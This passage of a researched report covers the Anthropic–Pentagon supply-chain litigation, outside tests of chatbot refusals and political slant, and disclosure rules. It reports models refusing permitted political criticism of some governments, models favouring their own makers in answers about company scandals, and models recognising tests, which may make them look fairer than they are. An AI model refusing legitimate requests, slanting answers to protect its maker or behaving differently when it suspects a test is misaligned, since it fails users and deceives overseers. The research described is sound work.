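| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result so far | Judge Lin set the designation aside | A divided panel upheld the designation |

Contractors have more to do under Section 4713. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that many must look for any use of Anthropic's products in their defence work and report it within three business days. The law firm thought an aggressive reading could cover software a contractor wrote with Claude's help.

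### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation and both social media orders on 26 March but left the department free to choose another supplier. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), government lawyers had acknowledged at the hearing that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, and the government's purchasing agency restored access to Anthropic's products on 3 April.

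On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and applied Section 3252 too broadly. She reasoned that the law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Anthropic lost a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and several agencies won because they had taken no final action.

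The department's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach or alter a model once the department installed it, and that the department tested each new version first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

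On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one instance, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic says it worked with the agency to fix the problem.

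The majority's reading of "manipulate" mattered most. The 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilful control, which requires no bad motive. Anthropic's good intentions therefore did not matter. Its lack of a remote off switch did not help either, because the department would eventually need newer models, and Anthropic would shape each one in training.

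Judge Karen Henderson dissented. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, she read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it required deliberate subversion through deception. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower Section 3252, so the two rulings are compatible on the statutes. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism had motivated the government, while the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The rulings differ partly because Judge Lin was also reviewing the two social media orders, which went far beyond any contract and attacked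 the company's ideology. But both designations relied on Michael's memo, which cited Anthropic's behaviour in the press as well as its contract terms, so Judge Lin's account fits the memo better than the majority's.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary, whereas Congress's own statements about the law point to a different kind of threat. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases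 this prediction on a small sample of three cases since 2018. The Section 4713 designation remains in force in the meantime.

### Who should decide

The government's best argument is about democratic control, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Soldiers also need to know that a system will work when they use it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an overseas operation. Amodei later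 told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

A department spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* also said the department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice. But a commander could still object to a private company deciding whether a particular operation complied with them, especially since the boundaries of "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are unclear.

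Anthropic's side points out that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In a brief excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, former national security officials accepted that the department could choose a different product but argued that it could not punish Anthropic for its speech or values. Anthropic also knew more than its customer about how Claude fails. If companies risk losing other business when they admit that a model is unfit for some purpose, they have a reason to keep quiet about its weaknesses.

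The two positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. The government can decide how its forces fight without forcing any particular company to sell to it, and ending the contract would have respected both principles. Subcontractors are the harder problem, because other companies also sold the military products that contained Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a clean break was more practical than examining each of those uses. A month earlier, Judge Lin had pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already appear to restrict subcontracts with excluded companies, and had found nothing in the record explaining why the department thought those rules inadequate. Her point is persuasive for the Section 3252 designation, since that law requires officials to explain to Congress which milder measures they considered, and Hegseth mentioned none in his letters.

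### Leverage on both sides

When only a few companies make frontier models, each can insist on some terms. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and the department allowed up to 180 days to remove it. Even after the designation, officials discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. A government with dozens of equivalent suppliers would have had little reason to keep negotiating with one it had called a threat.

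This leverage was limited because a supplier's refusal protects a guardrail only if its competitors refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the February ban. There are so few suppliers that the department could remove a guardrail from almost the entire frontier market by persuading a handful of them.

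The department's own spending gave it little leverage over Anthropic. An agreement worth $200 million over two years comes to at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. The pressure came from the department's influence over Anthropic's customers and partners. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

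Anthropic's dependence on a few compute suppliers made the threat more serious. It rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google, which also sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. A developer with many small suppliers could have replaced those that left, but few companies can provide chips on the scale Anthropic needs. The government later stopped defending the ban, but another state with power over the same cloud companies might find a lawful way to make a similar threat.

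Opacity also gave the government an argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" during the hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If the military may exclude a supplier because nobody can fully inspect its model, it could exclude any frontier developer on the same ground, and its choice may depend on how well each company gets on with officials.

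A military contract does not necessarily change a company's public chatbot. Anthropic supplied the department with separate models, called Claude Gov, under a separate usage policy. A company could therefore accept "any lawful use" for the military and keep its public rules unchanged. It could also let the two sets of rules converge to save money, and customers could not easily find out.

### Requests that leave no record

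Much of what the public knows about this dispute, including three months of emails between Amodei and Michael, became available because Anthropic sued. A company that gives way has no reason to go to court, so the known cases are mostly those in which a company resisted, and they are a poor guide to how often others comply. The court documents do not show whether the vendors Hegseth praised once had similar limits and dropped them.

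Officials sometimes apply pressure in public. In February 2024, an Indian minister complained that Gemini had broken Indian law with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. The ministry then advised platforms to seek permission before offering unreliable AI models to the public, but withdrew that part of its advice two weeks later. Outsiders could not see what Google changed or what else the two sides discussed.

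American law distinguishes persuasion from coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing other people's speech. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), it held that people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts lacked standing to sue. They could not trace the removals to the government, because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating the same material. Tracing a chatbot's refusal to political pressure would be harder still, since the developer might not know which stage of training had caused the refusal.

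Austin's complaint that executives and officials settle such questions in private, as with the White House accord, is hard to confirm or dismiss. Researchers who send a model the same questions every week can find when it began to refuse one. To learn whether an official asked for the change, they would need the company's correspondence or someone willing to talk.

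## How outsiders test a model's guardrails

An outsider who cannot see a company's rules can still send requests to its model and compare the answers. In a paired-prompt test, two requests differ in only one respect. If a model writes a flyer against King Charles III but refuses an otherwise identical one against the King of Thailand, the cause is either the change of target or chance, and repeating both requests shows which is more likely. The method is inexpensive and needs no help from the developer, but it seldom shows why a model responds as it does.

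### The flyer test in full

The Oversight Board chose ten jurisdictions for its study. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. The test then had five steps:

1. The researchers wrote seven requests with blanks for the jurisdiction and the target. Two asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material that justified or satirised violence.
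2. They filled the blanks with four targets in each jurisdiction: a named leader, an office such as "the King", a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole.
3. They sent every request to ten models from six companies, five times each, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. A short system prompt told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly.
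4. They sorted the answers into refusals and fulfilled requests. A flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal, as did a limerick without any criticism.
5. They compared the refusal rates for the two groups of jurisdictions.

This design allows 7 × 10 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 14,000 requests. Technical failures removed 476, which left 13,524 responses.

There were too many answers to read by hand, so people labelled a sample of 1,090 and the Board used it to tune seven automatic classifiers, one for each kind of request. The Board then tested the classifiers on 390 new responses. Two reviewers independently judged each response, and the classifiers matched the final human verdict 97% of the time. The errors were spread across models and jurisdictions, so they are unlikely to explain a large gap between the groups.

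The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticizing the restrictive jurisdictions, but only 14% of those criticizing the permissive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert 2026) reports a refusal rate of 45% for China.

### How certain the 20-point gap is

Suppose each group had contained 500 independent requests. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one test to the next, would be:

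√(0.34 × 0.66/500 + 0.14 × 0.86/500) ≈ 0.026

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the gap would be 20 points, plus or minus about 5. The Board's design allowed up to 2,000 critical requests per group, and using all of them would cut the margin to about 2.6 points.

These margins are too small because the requests were not independent. With five repetitions, 500 requests are only 100 different requests, each asked five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused the flyer against Xi Jinping all five times, and the researchers learned almost nothing new from the fifth refusal. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repetitions and ρ measures how alike the repeated answers are. If ρ is 0.8, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The margin is multiplied by the square root of 4.2, so it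 grows from about 5 points to more than 10.

The small number of jurisdictions matters even more. The Board had only five restrictive and five permissive ones, and the responses to every request about Thailand, for example, depend on what the models learned about Thailand. Suppose refusal rates typically differ from their group's average by 12 points among the restrictive jurisdictions and by 8 among the permissive ones. The standard error is then √(12²/5 + 8²/5) ≈ 6.4 points. With so few jurisdictions, the margin of error is about 15 points, and more requests about the same ten places would not reduce it.

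Using a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.63 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27.10. The raw percentages give a ratio of only about 3.2 because they pool models that never refuse with models that often do. Given the interval, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The estimate also doesn't account for differences in wording, and the Board used only two wordings for critical material. Anyone repeating the study would learn more by sending twenty different wordings once each than by sending two wordings ten times each.

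### Which models refused

The average hides large differences between models. This table shows refusals of critical flyers and poems for eight of the ten.

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
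| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was cautious about every kind of government, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote whatever the researchers asked for. Google's two models differed by 30 points on the restrictive jurisdictions, so a buyer who has tested one of a company's models still knows little about its others.

Speech laws do not predict the refusals very well either. Turkey enforces such laws, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan. Taiwan has strong protections for speech but the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of critical requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Taiwanese law cannot explain that gap, so the refusals may depend on how contested a subject is, or on what Chinese sources have written about it.

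In the Board's table on Taiwan, the rows for Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI contradict the rates in the text. The labels look swapped. For example, the row labelled DeepSeek-R1 shows no refusals, which is the text's result for Gemini 3 Flash.

### When the models gave opinions

The models declined 41% of the opinion questions for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. They also refused 94% of requests involving violence for the permissive group and 92% for the restrictive one. When they did answer the opinion questions, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive one.

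The models' reasoning explains the apparent conflict between these results. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 that advised against it in permissive jurisdictions. A "no" may therefore mean that a protest would be dangerous, not that the government deserves support, and a test that records only "yes" or "no" cannot capture this difference.

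Models that rarely decline to answer also dominate the results. DeepSeek-V3.2 was favourable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them. Grok 4 Fast was favourable to the Turkish authorities in none of its 60 answers, but it was favourable to the American authorities in only 3% of 31, so it may simply tend to answer unfavourably.

### Why the cause stays hidden

Because the Board saw only the answers, it could not tell whether a refusal came from training data, post-training or a deliberate rule. The Board suggests that weak tendencies may come from training data and more consistent ones from post-training. That is a reasonable guess, but even a consistent refusal may not reflect a deliberate rule, because post-training can turn a slight preference among raters into a nearly uniform refusal. Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want*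 that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, that gives some support to the training-data explanation. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but a state that controls its press also shapes the text that models learn from. The Board's study cannot test this because all its requests were in English. Tang's news agency, the Associated Press, asked several AI companies about the Board's findings and received no immediate reply.

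A model's explanation for a refusal isn't conclusive, since some models cited policies to the Board that apparently did not exist. Researchers can learn more by changing the circumstance the model cites and seeing whether the answer changes. If a model cites Thai law, a researcher can add that the protest is in Brisbane, where the flyer is legal. If the model keeps refusing at the same rate, Thai law was probably not the reason. Some developers of open-weight models also release the version from before post-training, and comparing the two versions can show which stage introduced a refusal. Neither check can show whether an official asked for the refusal.

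According to Calvert, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. A test like the Board's could show the agency a distortion but not the company's reasons for it, which matter for enforcement. The Board proposes that companies disclose government requests and tell users when a law or official pressure affected an answer.

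### How two companies measure their own slant

Refusals are fairly easy to count. Political slant is harder to measure because the tester must first decide what an unslanted answer looks like, and OpenAI and Anthropic define that differently.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias as five faults in an answer: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully without being asked to, and refusing political questions without a good reason. The test's roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI used its own GPT-5 thinking model to grade every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

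The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses aren't about politics, so the rate among those that are could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased. And if ChatGPT gave a billion responses a day, up to 100,000 of them could show signs of bias.

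Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts more strictly than the Oversight Board did. It has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposing sides, such as one essay for Democratic health policy and one for Republican. A model counts as even-handed if its two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. Separate scores record whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own.

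In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the first four scores as roughly equal. The comparison was not quite fair, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. But Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test on equal terms.

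Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Scores this close to 100% make good models hard to tell apart, so the test will soon need harder questions.

The two definitions can lead to opposite results. If a model answers an angry liberal with angry liberal rhetoric and an angry conservative with equally angry conservative rhetoric, Anthropic's main measure would probably rate the pair as even-handed, while OpenAI's would mark down both answers for amplifying the user's slant.

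A good score on either test may also be a poor guide to how a model handles other subjects. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of political requests. The Oversight Board found that the same model refused 59% of requests for critical flyers and poems about restrictive jurisdictions. Anthropic asked mainly about American politics and used its own system prompt, whereas the Board asked about foreign rulers and used a generic one. An exile group choosing a model would learn more from the Board's figure.

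### Slant depends on who asks

Many academic tests give a model a political questionnaire and place it on a left-right scale. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the result depends on who seems to be asking. They asked six models survey questions and compared the answers with those of Americans who lean Democratic or Republican.

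On 500 questions that divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the researchers added one sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The leftward shift may be smaller only because the models had less room to move left.

When Törnberg and Schimmel gave no identity, the models usually predicted that the questioner was a researcher or pollster, and in 75% of cases that this person wanted the answer Democrats favour. These predictions are self-reports, so they deserve the same caution as a model's explanation of a refusal. The change in the answers is stronger evidence. A headline that a model "leans left" describes how it responds to an anonymous questioner, and a conservative user may get very different answers.

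Outsiders can also measure slant by asking people to judge models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a study in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to Stanford GSB, users saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model's answers on 18 of the 30 questions.

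Participants rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Anthropic's test also put Gemini ahead of GPT-5, although it used a different method and probably different versions. Perceived slant is an imperfect measure because a true answer will seem slanted to someone who rejects the facts. But participants from both parties agreed, so the result is harder to dismiss as one side's sensitivity. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, so the system prompt can matter as much as the choice of model.

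### Do models share their makers' ideology?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested models without asking direct political questions. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in each of the UN's six official languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They defined a model's ideology as the pattern of people it describes favourably.

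The patterns varied with both region and language. Western models wrote more favourably about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models writing in English were more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese, which were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

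The title goes further than the evidence, because Buyl and colleagues measured the models' descriptions, not the views of the people who built them. A Chinese company's model may favour Chinese leaders because of its staff, Chinese law or the Chinese text it learned from. The same model's position also shifted when the researchers changed the language, which a creator's fixed ideology would not explain. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so the results could understate its slant if it graded slanted descriptions as neutral.

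### Do models protect their makers?

A company has a direct interest in what its model says about the company itself. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 templates to ask 21 of those companies' models about them. Judge models scored how favourable each answer was without being told which model had written it. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before the test, which prevented them from choosing the analysis that gave the most striking result.

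Finke and Casper measured partiality as the extra favour a company's models show to that company. They adjusted for the fact that some companies' scandals are worse than others and some models write more favourably about everyone, since either difference would make a simple comparison misleading. Suppose answers are scored from 0 to 1. Company A's models average 0.60 on stories about A and 0.50 on other stories, while everyone else's models average 0.40 and 0.45. The partiality of A's models is roughly (0.60 − 0.50) − (0.40 − 0.45) = 0.15.

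| Company | Partiality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four companies' models favoured their makers by more than chance would explain. In one example, Grok 4.3 read a post about Grok looking up Elon Musk's opinions and told the user they did not need to change their dealings with xAI. A single answer like that looks like ordinary judgement, and the pattern appears only across thousands of answers. The findings for DeepSeek and Alibaba rest on few stories, some of which the researchers added by hand.

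Finke and Casper consider three explanations: the company intended the bias, the company caused it by accident, or the model developed a goal of protecting its maker. To support the first, they cite the passage in Anthropic's constitution where the company asks Claude to avoid harming its reputation. This is weak evidence, because the passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and Anthropic also writes in the constitution that Claude should not privilege the company's interests. Still, a model could plausibly generalize a warning about reputation to cover criticism in the news.

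*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added one line to the system prompt telling a model, truthfully or falsely, which model it was. The models preferred the company associated with the name they had been given, even when both the model and the company were fictional. A chatbot may therefore favour its maker simply because it has been told its own name, without being trained to be loyal. Consumer apps normally include that name in the system prompt, so tests that leave it out could understate the bias.

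The bias does not appear in every kind of task. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models read a post labelled with a company's name, then estimate the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same estimate whether or not the label was OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the label was Google. These results are compatible with Finke and Casper's, because a forecast about technology affects a company's reputation less than a scandal does. Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use models from more than one company, or no models at all, for politically sensitive work.

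### How these tests go wrong

A model may change before outsiders publish their tests of it. The Oversight Board sent its requests in March 2026 and published in July, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. One name may also cover more than one version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the August update gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. Two people could therefore test "GPT-5.6 Sol" on the same day and correctly report different results. A useful test records the exact version, the product, the settings and the date.

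*Test results can differ between the programming interface (API) and the app.* Researchers usually test through the API because it lets them send thousands of requests, but the app adds a system prompt and other safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API without a system prompt and 94% of the time in the Claude app. In long conversations about elections, the app scored slightly lower than the API, at 88% compared with 90%. A regulator who wants to know how the model responds to ordinary users should repeat at least part of a test in the app.

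When a model refuses a request, another model sometimes answers instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered whenever Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the testers counted Opus 4.8's answers, and much lower when they counted refusals as failures. Testers who don't record which model answered could miss the refusals.

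*Models can recognise tests.* In Finke and Casper's study, at least 23 answers from two Claude models included suspicions, for instance that the user was checking whether the model would believe fabricated documents about Anthropic. At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest models showed the least. These models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because the model may recognise the test. Prompts copied from real users' questions are harder to recognise as a test than a list of 62 political statements.

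A model used to grade answers can share the bias it is meant to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% between human raters. But two models trained on similar text can agree because they make the same mistake. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified far-left text 19.2% of the time but far-right text only 2.0%.

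Graders can also disagree about the standard. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the largest disagreement, over Llama 4, to pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked. GPT-5 sometimes graded these pairs as even-handed. Human labels on a random sample, like the Oversight Board's 390, are the best protection against this, especially if the labellers hold different political views.

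*The terms of service deter researchers.* Two of the Board's seven requests, and up to 4,000 of its 14,000 messages, concerned violence against political leaders. An academic who sent those from an ordinary account might look like someone planning an attack and could lose access halfway through a study. The terms also ban using a model's answers to build a competitor, and a company could wrongly apply that ban to a researcher who trains a classifier on those answers.

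Assessors invited by a company have more protection than other researchers, but the company chooses them. Other researchers depend on the company tolerating their tests. Under a policy like Anthropic's on suspected competitors, since withdrawn, a researcher could unknowingly publish degraded answers as the model's normal behaviour.

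## What disclosure rules require

The Oversight Board could count refusals, but it would have needed the developers' records to find out why the models refused. American and European rules now require developers to hand over some of those records. Where the rules cover models' everyday behaviour, the information mostly goes to a government buyer or a regulator. The American state laws that require publication deal almost entirely with catastrophes. As of December 2026, none of these rules would require Google to tell a user why Gemini refused to write a flyer about the King of Thailand.

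The table compares the main rules by the layer of guardrail they expose. "If asked" means that a federal agency may request the information but does not have to.

| | US federal purchasing memo | EU AI Act and code of practice | California and New York frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | The agency buying the model | Mostly the EU's AI Office | The public, but some reports go only to the state |
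| Training data | A summary card | Public summary, with details for the AI Office | No |
| Post-training | Steps that affect accuracy, if asked | Methods, and the model specification under the code | Only for catastrophic risk |
| System prompt | If asked | Under the code | No |
| Safety filter | Types of blocked output, if asked | Safeguards against systemic risk | Safeguards against catastrophic risk |
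| Usage policy | Always | Yes | General restrictions on use |
| Restricted access | Not listed | How the provider distributes the model | Only for catastrophic risk |

### What federal buyers can ask

Memo M-26-04, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells federal agencies how to apply the truth-seeking and neutrality principles of Executive Order 14319 when they buy language models. The office's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set a minimum that agencies must request from every vendor:

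- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that breach the principles

This adds little to what large developers already publish, and a general inbox is enough for the last item. An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, for example in a chatbot that serves the public. The longer list includes:

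- training steps that affect how factual the answers are
- system prompts, especially instructions for questions where the facts are incomplete or disputed
- the types of output that filters block
- the methods and results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- any training outside the United States, and the country where it happened
- changes made to comply with other governments' regulations
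- prompts, filters or further training that a reseller added

The item on other governments covers regulations from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", which includes American states as well as China. An agency could therefore learn that a developer had changed its model to comply with Colorado's law. It would not learn of a change that the White House had requested, or of one made after a foreign official's phone call if no regulation required it.

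The memo does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. Much of the military's use of Claude would probably be exempt. Agencies also don't have to make these requests for a model obtained under a free, open-source licence, or for AI that a contractor happens to use in its own paperwork. They are supposed to check free models before using them, but no vendor has to answer their questions.

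Under the memo, agencies should make the disclosures a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a breach. The memo is in force and expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It does not require agencies to publish what vendors tell them.

In June 2026, the government proposed a stricter contract clause for federal purchases generally, quoted in *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026). The executive order allows a model to contain a partisan judgment if users can readily see it. The proposed clause forbids contractors from intentionally embedding such judgments, even if users can see them. If the government adopts that wording, a vendor could no longer protect a contested rule by disclosing it.

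### What the EU's AI Office can see

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to companies that provide general-purpose models. Each provider must publish a summary of the content it trained on. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. That documentation covers training methods, the main design choices, what the model is meant to optimise for, and how the provider looked for bias in its data. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of these requirements unless they pose "systemic risk".

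Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, so a model that discouraged political criticism across Europe could in theory qualify. Most companies follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps them show they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over whether those count as systemic.

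The code also has the most direct requirement in any of these rules. A signatory's report on a systemic-risk model must specify how the company intends the model to behave: the principles it should follow, how it should prioritize instructions, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. An official at the AI Office could look up whether Google had told Gemini to avoid insulting royalty, but the public could not, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to deal with systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this requirement, and Meta refused to sign.

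The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026, although they have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026, 3% would be about $1.4 billion.

### What three American states require

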